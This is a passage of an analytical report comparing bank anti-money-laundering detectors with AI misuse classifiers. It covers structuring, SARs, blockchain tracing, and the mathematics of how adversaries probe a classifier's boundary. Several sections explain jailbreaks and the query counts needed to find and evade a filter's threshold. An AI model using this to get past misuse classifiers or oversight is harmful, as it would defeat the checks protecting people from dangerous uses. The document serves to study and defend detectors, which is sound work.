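# How money launderers learn what detectors catch, and what this implies for AI misuse filters

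## How money-laundering detectors and AI misuse filters decide

Money laundering means disguising criminal proceeds as lawful money. It is usually divided into three stages, which *AMLGENTEX* (Östman, Callisen and colleagues, 2025) builds into a simulator of bank transactions. In placement, the money enters the financial system. In layering, the launderer moves it between accounts to obscure its origin, and in integration the launderer spends or invests it like ordinary income. Real cases can be much simpler. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (Jensen and Iosifidis, 2023) explains that under the international standards for banks, practically any dealing with criminal proceeds counts as laundering. It cites a United Nations estimate that laundering amounts to 2.1 to 4% of the world economy. *AMLGENTEX* cites $3.1 trillion of illicit funds in 2023, and an estimate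 that efforts to stop laundering may succeed as little as 0.2% of the time. All these figures are rough because launderers hide their activity.

Governments rely on banks and other financial firms to spot money laundering. Each firm runs detectors, which here means any rules, models or human reviews that sort activity into allowed and suspicious. In the past few years, AI companies have also built detectors to stop people from using AI systems for things like making weapons or breaking into computers. Both kinds of detector face opponents who study them. Launderers have done this for half a century and have left a much longer record than exists for AI.

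### A cash deposit at a bank

Suppose the owner of a car wash in the United States deposits $9,400 in cash into a business account on Monday and $9,300 on Wednesday. The cash may come from the week's sales or from a drug dealer.

The bank made its first check when the owner opened the account. Staff verified the owner's identity, asked what the business did and recorded its beneficial owners, the people who actually own or control it. A bank uses such answers to build a risk profile, often simply low, medium or high, which helps determine how often staff review the file. In November 2026 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that administers the country's anti-laundering rules, proposed a revised version of the American rules on these checks, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN proposes revised customer due diligence rule* (2026).

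Currency transaction reports (CTRs) follow a fixed rule. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, a financial institution must file one when a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day. The bank adds up the day's cash, verifies who brought it and on whose behalf, and sends the report to FinCEN. Filing a CTR does not imply suspicion. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit for Congress, puts the equivalent in 2023 at about $72,880. Institutions filed 21.5 million CTRs in fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). GAO found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to open about 5.4% of the CTRs filed from 2014 through 2023. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has told lawmakers that the department is considering higher reporting thresholds, according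 to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

The car wash stayed below $10,000 on both days, so the bank did not file a currency transaction report (CTR). If the owner chose the amounts to avoid the report, the owner was structuring, which means splitting or sizing transactions to avoid a reporting or screening requirement. Structuring is a crime in its own right.

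Banks look for structuring through transaction monitoring, the search of account activity for unusual patterns. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which writes the manual for US bank examiners, gives sample filters in *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*. One picks out cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000, and would catch both of the car wash's deposits. Another adds up smaller sums, such as repeated deposits of $3,000 that reach $30,000 within 15 days. The council also describes a bank whose structuring filter responds only to daily totals above $10,000, and so misses the customers it is meant to detect. These numbers are illustrations, and each bank chooses its own thresholds, restricts access to the system and is supposed to test the settings periodically. Large banks typically run automated systems that can combine many rules, or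 compare a customer's activity with its own past and with similar businesses. Comparing an account only with its own past can miss one that has behaved oddly from its first day, because its activity shows no change.

An alert prompts an analyst to read the customer's file and perhaps ask the owner where the cash came from. The analyst then either dismisses the alert or recommends a suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report to FinCEN. The federal regulation, eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, requires a SAR when at least $5,000 is at stake and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime, that the customer designed the transaction to evade the rules, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. According to the commentary *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators’ New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity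 Reports* (2025), the Federal Reserve and other regulators confirmed in October 2025 that a sum near $10,000 does not by itself require a SAR, though they still expect banks to have programmes that detect structuring. The FFIEC calls the decision to file a SAR "an inherently subjective judgment".

The process is also slow. The bank has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. That period starts only once a reviewer has found the activity suspicious, so a report may come months after the deposit. Institutions filed 4.8 million SARs in fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN.

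No one at the bank may tell the car-wash owner about the suspicious activity report (SAR) or disclose anything that would reveal its existence, but the bank may mention its suspicion. The Federal Reserve, FDIC, FinCEN, NCUA and OCC explained the difference in their *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (September 2026). A bank may ask about the source of funds, reject a deposit and give suspected fraud as the reason, or tell a customer that an account restriction or closure may relate to suspicious activity. The agencies accept that a customer who knows the rules may deduce from this that a SAR exists.

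An account that stays open is weak evidence that its deposits looked innocent. Police can ask a bank to keep a suspect's account open, and the bank can keep filing suspicious activity reports on continuing activity every few months without the customer noticing.

### A deposit at a crypto exchange

In many countries, cryptocurrency exchanges, where people trade cryptocurrency for other currencies, also check identities and report suspicious activity. A bank sees only the transactions that pass through its own books, but an exchange can also see transfers made elsewhere in most cryptocurrencies. These run on a blockchain, a public ledger that shows every transfer between addresses without naming the people who control them.

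Blockchain analytics software traces cryptocurrency payments and scores addresses for links to crime. The companies that sell it group addresses that seem to have a single owner, for example because one payment draws on several of them at once. They label the groups using sanctions lists, court papers, victims' reports and their own investigations. When a customer deposits ten coins at an exchange, the software follows the coins backwards. It might find that eight came from another exchange and two came from a ransomware gang three transfers earlier, which gives the deposit a 20% indirect exposure to crime. Depending on its policy, the exchange may then credit the deposit, hold it for an analyst or freeze it. Tracing companies use different methods to apportion coins that have been mixed together, so two exchanges can score the same deposit differently.

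Launderers try to break the trail of transactions with mixers and chain-hopping. A mixer is a service or protocol that pools many users' cryptocurrency to hide which output belongs to which input. Chain-hopping means moving value across several blockchains or tokens, so that an investigator has to start tracing again on each one. But the ledger is permanent, and addresses may be labeled only after the funds have moved. A deposit that passed in March may be scored as risky in June because someone has since identified an address earlier in its trail.

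### A request to an AI service

An AI service screens text, whereas a bank screens money. Developers train chatbots to decline harmful requests, such as a request for instructions to make a nerve agent. The chatbots usually decline, but sometimes the training fails. A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI system that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests, so a person who has one doesn't need to find a new one for each question.

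Developers therefore add misuse classifiers, models that screen an AI system's inputs, outputs or internal activity and block or flag dangerous use. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, generates training examples for its classifiers from written rules, as it explains in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. One rule is that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with synthesizing Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents. A check that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes doubtful ones to a more compute-intensive classifier for a final judgment. This resembles a bank's system, in which analysts review automated alerts, except that software does both jobs while the user waits.

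Some misuse shows only over many conversations. A reviewer can infer little from a single question about how to scan a computer network, but a good deal from two hundred questions about one hospital's network. Companies can review an account's history, with software or staff, and warn the user, restrict the account or close it. How much a closure hinders the user depends on what a new account requires. If an email address and a payment card are enough, the user can return the same day. People who run a downloadable model on their own computers face only the model's trained refusals, because the classifiers and account reviews are part of the company's service.

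### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

Jensen and Iosifidis describe a laundering detector as a score combined with a threshold. Let x be what the bank has recorded about a transaction, such as its amount and date, and let F(x) be the estimated probability that the bank should report it. The system raises an alarm when F(x) ≥ ε, where ε is a threshold the bank sets. A bank can apply the same scheme to a whole account or customer, just as an AI company can score a message, a conversation or a user.

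The decision boundary separates what a detector lets through from what it flags. In this notation, it is the set of points where F(x) = ε. For the CTR rule, the boundary is one published number. A bank's monitoring system may have a boundary that depends on dozens of features, and the bank keeps it private. An AI classifier's boundary lies somewhere between text about chemistry homework and text about a nerve agent, and even the developer cannot write it down. The developer, like everyone else, has to submit text and see whether the classifier flags it.

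Lowering ε catches more offenders but also flags more innocent people. An innocent case that a detector flags is a false positive, such as the car-wash owner whose $9,400 was earned honestly or the chemistry student whose question the chatbot refuses.

False positives dominate whenever the thing sought is rare, and laundering and dangerous AI use are both rare. Take 100,000 customers of whom one in 1,000 is a launderer, and a detector that catches 90% of launderers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. There are 100 launderers, and the detector flags 90 of them. There are 99,900 innocent customers, and it flags 999. Of the 1,089 flags, 90 are correct, or about 8%. In general, if p is the share of illicit cases, t the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of innocent cases that it flags, then

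share of flags that are correct = tp / (tp + f(1 − p)).

Alarms are wrong so often mainly because laundering is rare. If one customer in 10,000 is a launderer, less than 1% of the same detector's alarms are correct. Real systems perform about as badly. Jensen and Iosifidis cite a finding that more than 98% of laundering alarms can be false. This detector would produce that share of false alarms if about one case in 4,400 were illicit.

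Even when a filter is much more accurate, most of its blocks can still be mistakes. In a month of real traffic, Anthropic's newer system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, one-twentieth of the 1% in the example. Suppose that one request in 100,000 is dangerous (an invented figure) and that the system stops 90% of those. In a million requests, it would block nine dangerous ones and about 500 harmless ones, so about 98% of its blocks would be mistakes.

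False alarms in the two systems affect different people. A bank's false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and the customer may never hear of it. When an AI classifier blocks a harmless request, the user gets no answer. This is one reason to check in stages, because a first check that only escalates requests can be wrong often without blocking anyone. The final threshold must still be set to let most innocent people through, so an offender who looks enough like them can get through too.

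Defenders also have trouble finding out whether their detectors work. Banks generally hear little about what became of their SARs, which record only suspicions. Östman and colleagues count the resulting shortage of reliable labels among the field's main difficulties. When a bank trains a model on its old SARs, the model learns what analysts found suspicious, and the laundering they missed enters the training data as normal business.

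### Opponents who test the detector

So far, this section has assumed that neither innocent nor guilty people change their behaviour because of the detector. An adaptive adversary is one who does. The standard example from banking is the launderer who splits deposits to get around the CTR rule. In AI, Anthropic describes jailbreaks that evolved as its models became harder to attack, and it redesigned its classifiers after testing exposed weaknesses in the earlier ones. Detectors are also subject to drift, a loss of accuracy that occurs when their inputs change, whether or not anyone intends it. A monitoring system tuned when most bank customers used cash would become less accurate as they switched to phone payments, even if all of them were honest.

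Adversaries can guess where a detector's boundary lies, read about it or bribe an employee. They can also probe, which means trying inputs on the detector to find the boundary. A launderer might send a modest sum through a new account before risking a large one. A person seeking dangerous help from a chatbot might reword a refused request and send it again.

The two fields differ most in the feedback a prober gets after an attempt. A chatbot's refusal appears within seconds, and no counterpart of the SAR rule forbids the company to reveal it, although the company can also flag an exchange silently and act on the account later. A launderer may wait weeks to learn anything, and then has to interpret a question about the source of funds, a frozen balance or an account that keeps working. With each failed attempt, the launderer can also lose money and an account in somebody's real name. A chatbot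 user may lose only a few seconds, unless the company closes the account and makes it hard to open another.

Evidence on how money launderers learn a detector's boundary, and how long the detector keeps working once they try, comes from mathematical theory about how many attempts they need, bank transaction data, court and investigation records, blockchain tracing and experiments on detection models. For AI misuse filters, the evidence comes from attacks that developers and outside testers staged before release, and from what companies have observed while the filters were in use.

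## How many attempts it takes to find a detector's boundary: the theory

Suppose a bank flags every cash deposit above a secret threshold between $0 and $10,000, and a launderer wants to find that threshold. The launderer first deposits $5,000. If the bank lets the deposit through, the threshold must be at least $5,000, so the launderer deposits $7,500 next. If the bank flags the deposit, the launderer deposits $2,500 next. Each attempt halves the range in which the threshold can lie, so after seven attempts the range is about $78 wide.

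Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, give the general formula. If G is the width of the starting range and η is the precision the prober wants, then

attempts needed = log₂(G / η), rounded up.

Finding the threshold to the nearest $100 takes seven attempts, because G / η is 100 and log₂ 100 is about 6.6. Finding it to the nearest dollar takes 14. No method can guarantee success in fewer, because each attempt has only two possible outcomes. Six attempts, for example, can tell apart at most 2⁶ = 64 positions of the threshold, but there are 100 to tell apart when finding it to the nearest $100.

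Keeping the threshold secret therefore gives little protection if launderers can test it freely. Some launderers have sent test deposits, but a failed test can have serious consequences for them.

### When a flag can end the search

Halving is fast because the prober aims each attempt at the middle of the remaining range, where the bank is as likely to flag it as to pass it. Seven attempts therefore bring 3.5 flags on average. Suppose each flag carries a 20% chance that someone identifies the launderer, which ends the search. Each attempt then has a 10% chance of ending in exposure, so the launderer completes all seven with a probability of 0.9⁷, or about 48%. The 20% is invented, but it shows how a modest risk per flag can add up to a large one over a short search.

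A launderer can trigger fewer flags by making more deposits. One who starts at $100 and goes up by $100 at a time will trigger at most one flag, and so has at least an 80% chance of escaping exposure, but may need 99 deposits to find the threshold. One who risks two flags can find it in 14 deposits, with at least a 64% chance of escape. If a bank makes each flag riskier for launderers, they have more reason to choose the slower method.

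The risk a flag poses to a launderer depends on what investigators do with it. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models banks that face fines for failing to report laundering. When the fines are excessive, banks also report less suspicious transactions, and the reports become less informative. More flags can therefore make probing safer. If over-reporting cut the chance of exposure per flag from 20% to 10%, the launderer in the example would complete the seven-step search about 69% of the time.

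### Slow, wrong or missing answers

Now suppose the bank takes three weeks to react to each deposit. Seven attempts, one after another, take 21 weeks, and the cautious method of raising the deposit by $100 at a time could take more than five years. The launderer can save time by making several deposits at once through different accounts, but this draws more flags. Nine deposits, spaced $1,000 apart, narrow the range to $1,000, and nine more narrow it to $100. That takes only six weeks, but it draws nine flags on average, and the chance of escaping exposure falls to about 20%.

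Answers can also be wrong. A bank may question a deposit for some unrelated reason, or pass one that it would normally stop. If one answer in 20 is misleading, all seven are right only 70% of the time. Repeating each test three times and taking the majority answer raises the launderer's chance of finding the right threshold to 95%. But this takes 21 deposits, and the chance of surviving them is about 13%. Repetition can overcome misleading answers when failure has no consequences, but when it does, each repetition adds to the danger.

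Silence does more harm to the prober than noise does, because it makes the threshold look higher than it is. If the threshold is $6,000 and the bank reports deposits above it without any visible reaction, all seven test deposits seem to succeed, and the launderer concludes that the threshold is above $9,900. A launderer who then moves $9,900 at a time is worse off than one who never probed and guessed $5,000.

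### Detectors with many features

Most detectors weigh many features at once, such as the size of deposits, their frequency and the age of the account. Much of the theory about these detectors comes from research on spam, where the spammer can change the words in a message.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described detection as a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary. Adversary holds a malicious item x and can disguise it as x′ at a cost W(x, x′). A spammer, for instance, pays with a weaker sales pitch. Adversary looks for the cheapest disguise that passes, and uses it only if

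W(x, x′) < ΔU,

where ΔU is what Adversary gains when the item passes instead of being caught. An adversary who could evade a detector may therefore still give up, because the disguise would destroy the point of the message.

The researchers tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When Adversary could add up to 20 words to each message, the same filter missed all 481. The researchers then built a filter that accounted for the chance that a given message was spam Adversary had disguised. It missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. But this result depends on the generous assumption that each player knew the other's costs exactly and that Adversary knew every setting of the ordinary filter.

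When both players kept adapting, the game never reached a stable state. Adversary added innocent-looking words, and the retrained filter treated those words as signs of spam. Adversary then dropped them, so after the next retraining the filter treated them as innocent again. The filter's performance alternated between two levels. A bank that retrains its detector only on recent cases could fall into a similar cycle, in which an old laundering method becomes safe to use again because launderers have stopped using it.

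Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the adversary knows the detector. Their adversary starts with one item that the detector flags and one that it passes, and can submit anything else to see what happens. Let c(x) be 1 if the detector flags x and 0 if it passes, and let a(x) be what it costs the adversary to use x instead of the item they would ideally send. The minimal adversarial cost is

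MAC = the smallest a(x) among all x with c(x) = 0.

The adversary has learned enough once they find an item that passes at this cost, or at no more than k times this cost. Lowd and Meek call a family of detectors learnable in this sense if the number of attempts grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features and of the length of the detector's description. With exponential growth, by contrast, each extra feature might double the number of attempts.

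They concentrated on linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and flag anything whose total exceeds a threshold. If the features are continuous quantities, like sums of money, the adversary can get as close to the minimal cost as they like. The adversary first changes the flagged item into the passing one, one feature at a time, until the outcome flips. From this point next to the boundary, they vary each feature in turn to estimate its weight, using the same halving method as before. The lowest-cost disguise changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost.

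Yes-or-no features, such as whether a word appears in a message, are harder. Lowd and Meek proved that determining whether a given feature can affect the outcome is computationally intractable in general (NP-complete). Yet if all changes count equally, the adversary can still find a disguise that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes.

The number of attempts can still be large. Lowd and Meek trained two kinds of spam filter on 500,000 Hotmail messages and simulated an adversary who tested words from a list. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median search took 261,000 attempts against one filter and 119,000 against the other. With 1,000 words, it took between 9,000 and 25,000, depending on the filter and the list. More than half the searches ended with at most 17% more word changes than the minimum needed. In 16% of the runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the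 search could not start because the adversary found no word that changed the outcome. Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyse, and note that an adversary who knows the field could use far fewer attempts.

A spammer with a test account can send 9,000 messages automatically, but a launderer can't make 9,000 test deposits. Even if each deposit had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the launderer, the chance of making all 9,000 without exposure would be 41%.

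### Why evading takes fewer attempts than copying

A launderer needs to find only the part of the boundary that applies to the deposits they plan to make. Suppose a bank's threshold for the size of a deposit depends on how many deposits the customer makes in a year, from 1 to 100. Halving finds the threshold for any one frequency in seven attempts, so finding all 100 thresholds takes 700. If the threshold also depends on a third feature with 100 possible values, such as the kind of account, finding every threshold takes 70,000. But a launderer who plans to make 20 deposits a year from one kind of account still needs only seven.

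Nelson and colleagues proved a more general version of this. They studied detectors for which either the flagged region or the passing region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. A ball is convex, for example, but a crescent is not. These detectors include linear classifiers and many anomaly detectors, such as those that pass anything within a certain distance of typical behaviour. Copying a convex boundary in general takes a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the number of features, but an adversary often needs far fewer to find one item that passes and is close to the one they wanted to use.

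Suppose a detector has 20 features and a convex flagged region, and the cost of a disguise is the sum of the costs of changing each feature. The adversary knows that the cheapest successful disguise costs between $100 and $10,000, and wants to find one that costs at most 10% more than the cheapest. The adversary picks a trial budget of $1,000 and, in each attempt, spends all of it on changing one feature in one direction. Trying both directions for every feature takes 40 attempts. If the detector flags all 40, convexity guarantees that it also flags every mixture of changes that costs $1,000 or less, so the cheapest successful disguise must cost more. If any attempt passes, $1,000 is enough. The adversary then repeats the test with a new budget from the remaining range. Six rounds narrow the range enough, so the adversary needs at most 240 attempts. No method can guarantee success in fewer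 than 20. At the 10% risk of exposure per attempt assumed earlier, a launderer would survive 20 attempts only 12% of the time, and 240 almost never.

These numbers depend heavily on which region is convex and how the adversary weighs changes to the original. When the passing region is convex, as in many anomaly detectors, the number of attempts Nelson and colleagues' method needs grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of features. For 20 features, that is on the order of millions. When the flagged region is convex but the adversary measures a disguise by its straight-line distance from the original, so that many small changes count for less than one large one, no method can guarantee a disguise within 10% of the smallest possible distance in fewer than about seven million attempts for 20 features.

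Probing fails against some detectors. Lowd and Meek give the example of one that passes only two items out of an exponentially large number. An adversary who already has one of them can find the other only by luck or by trying every possibility. Such a detector works like a password, and a bank could use one only by refusing nearly all its customers.

### When the defender announces the rule

The US rule on currency transaction reports is public, so nobody needs to probe for $10,000. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, studied what a defender should do in this situation. Their defender, whom they call Jury, publishes a classifier f, which gives each person x either +1 (accepted) or −1 (rejected). Each person can then change their features from x to y at a cost c(x, y), and chooses

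Δ(x) = the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y).

Acceptance is worth +1 and rejection −1, so a rejected person gains 2 by becoming accepted. They make the lowest-cost change that gets them accepted if its cost is less than 2, and otherwise change nothing. Dalvi and colleagues' game involves the same comparison of cost and gain, but here everyone can make it, including honest people.

Say a bank scores accounts from 0 to 10 by how ordinary they look. Innocent customers start above 6, and launderers start at 6 or below. Raising a score by one point costs 0.5 and being accepted is worth 2, so people will raise their score by anything less than four points to get in. If the bank announces that it will accept scores of at least 6, every launderer who starts above 2 can get in by raising their score to 6. If it announces a threshold of 10, every launderer gives up, because even one who starts at 5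 would have to spend 2.5, while all the innocent customers can still reach 10. The bank therefore sorts everyone correctly by setting a higher threshold than it would if nobody adapted. But an innocent customer who starts at 8 must now spend 1 to look more ordinary, and gains nothing from it except acceptance.

Banks already use a version of this idea. Their structuring filters look just below $10,000, where the public rule would send people.

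The bank in the example knows what every change costs. Hardt and colleagues showed that a defender with this knowledge can learn a nearly optimal rule efficiently if the costs are "separable", which roughly means that each state has its own cost, however a person reached it. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) argues that this assumption seems unrealistic because it makes moving between any two states free in at least one direction. Hardt and colleagues also proved that even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable for costs in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) restates this obstacle and examines the weaker goal of finding a local optimum.

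A defender can also publish a rule that is partly random. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) extends the game to rules that accept a person with some probability. If a bank reviews a random 5% of the deposits that pass its other checks, a launderer who knows the boundary perfectly and makes 20 deposits still has a 64% chance of at least one review.

### When secrecy helps and when it backfires

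Hardt and colleagues wrote that "secrecy is not a robust solution", because information about a classifier can leak, and outsiders can often infer it from the classifier's decisions. They acknowledged that in some cases a classifier may need secrecy to work well.

Secrecy can even harm the defender, as Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, showed. In their model the defender picks a rule that would work well if everyone knew it, and then hides it. People estimate the rule from the outcomes of others and adapt to their estimate. The researchers define

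price of opacity = error rate when people adapt to their estimate − error rate when they adapt to the real rule.

A positive price means the defender would do better to publish its rule. In the bank example, the innocent customer who starts at 8 must reach 10. If the bank hides the rule and the customer guesses that 9 is enough, they stop there and the bank wrongly flags the account. The bank set a high threshold because it expected people to move up to it, but secrecy keeps them from knowing how far to move.

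Ghalme and colleagues proved that secrecy must increase errors if the share of people whose outcome it changes is more than twice the published rule's error rate. Suppose the published rule is wrong about 3% of people and secrecy changes the outcome for 8%. Secrecy can correct at most the 3% that were already wrong, so at least 5% must be new mistakes, which is more than it can correct.

In a simulation with a single feature, keeping the rule secret raised the classifier's error rate by about 50 percentage points when people had seen only a few examples. The increase levelled off at about 30 points after roughly 100 examples, even though people's estimates of the rule were nearly perfect by then. People who adapt end up close to the boundary, so a tiny error in their estimate can put many of them on the wrong side. In a second test, on 20,222 loan requests from the lending platform Prosper,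 the increase was about 9 points when people had few examples and still about 4 when they had 4,096.

These results are weaker evidence for publishing a laundering detector than they may seem. Ghalme and colleagues also proved that whenever secrecy changes a person's outcome, it turns an acceptance into a rejection, because a person who knows the rule never does worse than one who has to guess. Whether secrecy helps therefore depends on who gets rejected. In the loan data, many were creditworthy applicants who had tried to improve their standing and misjudged how. But most honest bank customers don't adjust their deposits to suit a monitoring system. If only launderers adapt, hiding a given rule can only increase the number caught. The researchers also found a simulated population in which secrecy clearly helped, however many examples people saw.

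AI misuse filters fall somewhere between loan scoring and laundering detection, because honest users do adapt to them. If a classifier blocks a chemistry student's harmless question, the student may reword it and may be blocked again because the boundary is secret. Part of the harm from hiding an AI filter's boundary therefore falls on people with harmless questions, as it does with credit scoring.

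Most rules are partly secret. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes models in which people either see a randomly shifted version of the rule or learn only from people similar to themselves. The second case is like that of a launderer who knows what happened to a few associates' accounts.

### The launderer as a business

The models so far treat the person who earns the criminal money and the person who deals with the detector as one person. Most economic models of laundering have done the same, according to *Modeling the money launderer* (McCarthy, van Santen and Fiedler, 2015). The paper adds a second kind of launderer, a professional whose main business is outside crime and who chooses to spend some time laundering for others. In their model, the criminal and the launderer have separate interests, so bargaining between them affects deterrence.

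A boundary that is too expensive for any one criminal to find may still be worth finding for someone who sells the result as a service. Suppose that finding a bank's boundary costs $20,000 in frozen deposits and lost accounts. That is 20% of the money for a criminal with $100,000 to launder, but only 0.2% for a professional who moves $10 million for many clients.

How widely such knowledge spreads depends on how the market is organised. Ferwerda's *The money laundering market* describes a fragmented market, with specialised launderers and high search costs that lead to local monopolies. Criminals who struggle to find even one launderer are unlikely to compare several, so a discovery about one bank may stay with whoever made it.

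Criminals can also spend or invest dirty money without laundering it. *To Launder or Not to Launder* (Haak, 2025) models this choice. In the terms of the earlier models, this option limits how much getting past a detector is worth. If a dirty dollar is worth 70 cents to its owner, cleaning it can add at most 30 cents, which has to cover the launderer's fee and the cost of every failed test. A criminal who can pay suppliers in cash may never probe a bank.

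### Where real adversaries depart from the models

Lowd and Meek, like Nelson and colleagues, penalize the adversary for the final disguise but not for failed attempts. Both papers also assume that the adversary learns immediately and correctly whether each attempt was detected. These assumptions fit a chatbot user better than a launderer, except where the AI company flags attempts silently or closes accounts.

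The models also assume that the detector doesn't change while the adversary searches. Lowd and Meek leave open whether knowledge that defeats a filter today will still be useful tomorrow. Banks change their detectors, but slowly. *Simulating and Classifying Behavior in Adversarial Environments Based on Action-State Traces* (Borrajo, Veloso and Shah, 2020) describes how investigators at financial institutions discover a new method, recommend a control, and wait for the institution to adjust its models. By then launderers have often moved the money out of reach. A search that takes 21 weeks can still be useful to a launderer if the bank takes a year to respond.

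The theory also assumes that the adversary knows which features the detector uses and can set each one at will. A launderer can choose the size of a deposit but has little control over how a business compares with its competitors, which the detector may also use. AI users control only their text, and a classifier turns that text into internal quantities they can't see or adjust one by one. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty of working backwards from a promising set of features to a real email. The region that a modern AI classifier flags also isn't guaranteed to be convex. The bounds that Nelson and colleagues derive therefore don't apply to AI filters, whose boundaries could take more attempts to find, or fewer.

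Finally, most settings involve several detectors or several adversaries. *Networked Markets, Fragmented Data* (Zheng, Ni and colleagues, 2025) notes that sophisticated criminals deliberately spread their activity over several institutions, each of which sees only part of it. Launderers can also look for a lenient bank instead of studying a strict one. If each of ten banks has an independent 30% chance of tolerating a pattern of deposits, there is a 97% chance that at least one will tolerate it, and a launderer who tries them in turn will usually find one within three attempts. An AI service, by contrast, may have a single set of classifiers facing millions of users, who can divide the risk of probing by sharing their results. If seven people each make one of the seven attempts in the opening example and pool the results, all of them learn the threshold, and each has a 90% chance of escaping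 exposure.

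## What transaction data show around reporting thresholds

The US threshold for currency transaction reports (CTRs) is public, so a launderer who wants to avoid a report has to stay below $10,000 without appearing to do so on purpose.

If people shrink their transactions to avoid a public reporting threshold, there should be more transactions than expected just below it. Economists call this excess bunching, and they can measure it without knowing who made the transactions.

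### How splitting deposits became a crime

Until the late 1980s, courts in several parts of the United States did not treat splitting a deposit as a crime, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, an archived page from its manual for prosecutors. Because drug money was being laundered this way, Congress passed a law that took effect in January 1987. The law forbids splitting transactions, or causing a bank to file a false CTR or fail to file a required one, if the purpose is to evade the reporting rule.

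The Treasury also changed the reporting rule. According to GAO, from 1987 institutions had to add up cash transactions over a business day if they knew the same person was behind them. Two $6,000 deposits at one bank on one day therefore lead to a CTR. The same deposits made on different days or at different banks still don't, but they can count as structuring. The Federal Reserve and other regulators confirmed in October 2025 that deposits can be structuring even if they never exceed $10,000 at any one institution on any one day.

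In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a sharply divided Supreme Court made structuring much harder to prosecute. Proving that defendants knew about the bank's duty to report was no longer enough, and prosecutors also had to prove that they knew structuring was illegal. Investigators had generally not collected evidence that defendants knew this, so prosecutors had to drop many pending cases, and people already convicted began petitioning to overturn their convictions.

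Congress changed the law the same year. For offences completed after September 23, 1994, prosecutors need to prove only that the defendant acted to evade the reporting requirement. A person who deposits lawfully earned savings in portions of $9,000 to avoid the report commits the same offence as a drug dealer who does so.

### Why deposits just below $10,000 stand out

Keeping cash deposits just under $10,000 avoids a CTR, but it also gives banks a pattern to look for. Suppose, using invented figures, that 2% of ordinary cash deposits fall between $9,000 and $10,000, compared with 60% of deposits by people avoiding a CTR. If one customer in 1,000 is avoiding the report, a single deposit in that range raises the probability that the customer who made it is avoiding the report to about 3%. A second raises it to about 47%.

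The second step assumes that an ordinary customer's deposits are independent of one another, but often they aren't. A car wash that takes in about $9,400 every few days will deposit about that much each time, and after a few weeks its deposits will look like structuring. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*, Treasury Under Secretary Hurley has called it inefficient and unnecessary for banks to spend time and money reporting legitimate businesses for structuring.

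A launderer can make smaller or less regular deposits, but this takes more people, accounts and time. Screening software still easily detects the amounts, frequency and branches involved, according to *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (Ruehsen and Murphy, 2024). The paper describes structuring as so easy to spot that compliance staff regard the resulting suspicious activity reports (SARs) as something of a nuisance. Money services businesses, which include check cashers, money remitters and some cryptocurrency exchanges, were on course to file about 600,000 structuring-related SARs in 2023, and had filed more of them than banks over the preceding decade.

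GAO found that institutions filed about 167 million currency transaction reports (CTRs) in fiscal years 2014 through 2023. They filed another 20.5 million in fiscal 2024, or about 56,000 a day, according to ABA Banking Journal (2025). Annual filings rose about 62% between fiscal 2002 and 2023, and GAO names inflation as a possible contributor. This is a form of drift, because the rule now catches transactions that would have been well below the threshold at 1972 prices. An inflation-adjusted threshold would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

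### Measuring bunching in cryptocurrency trades

Banks rarely share transaction data, so outsiders struggle to count the deposits just below $10,000. Cryptocurrency exchanges, however, publish their trades, and *How strong are international standards in practice* (Nershi, 2025) uses that data to study a newer, lower threshold. In 2019 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-laundering standards, recommended that exchanges screen customers (collect and verify their identifying information) for transactions of 1,000 dollars or euros and above.

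By July 2020 countries had responded in three ways. Japan and the EU countries in the study required screening from the threshold upwards. The United States and Australia required exchanges to screen every customer, whatever the size of the trade. Turkey had not yet introduced any screening rule. If customers were avoiding screening, trades should bunch below 1,000 in the first group but not in the other two, where making a smaller trade would not change whether a customer was screened.

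Nershi collected trades from July 1 to September 3, 2020, using remote servers that queried each exchange every 15 to 150 seconds. This avoided websites that compile trading figures, where exchanges often exaggerate their volumes. The servers recorded 150 million trades on 66 exchanges. The final sample covers 22 exchanges where customers traded ordinary money for Bitcoin or Ethereum, the two most heavily traded cryptocurrencies.

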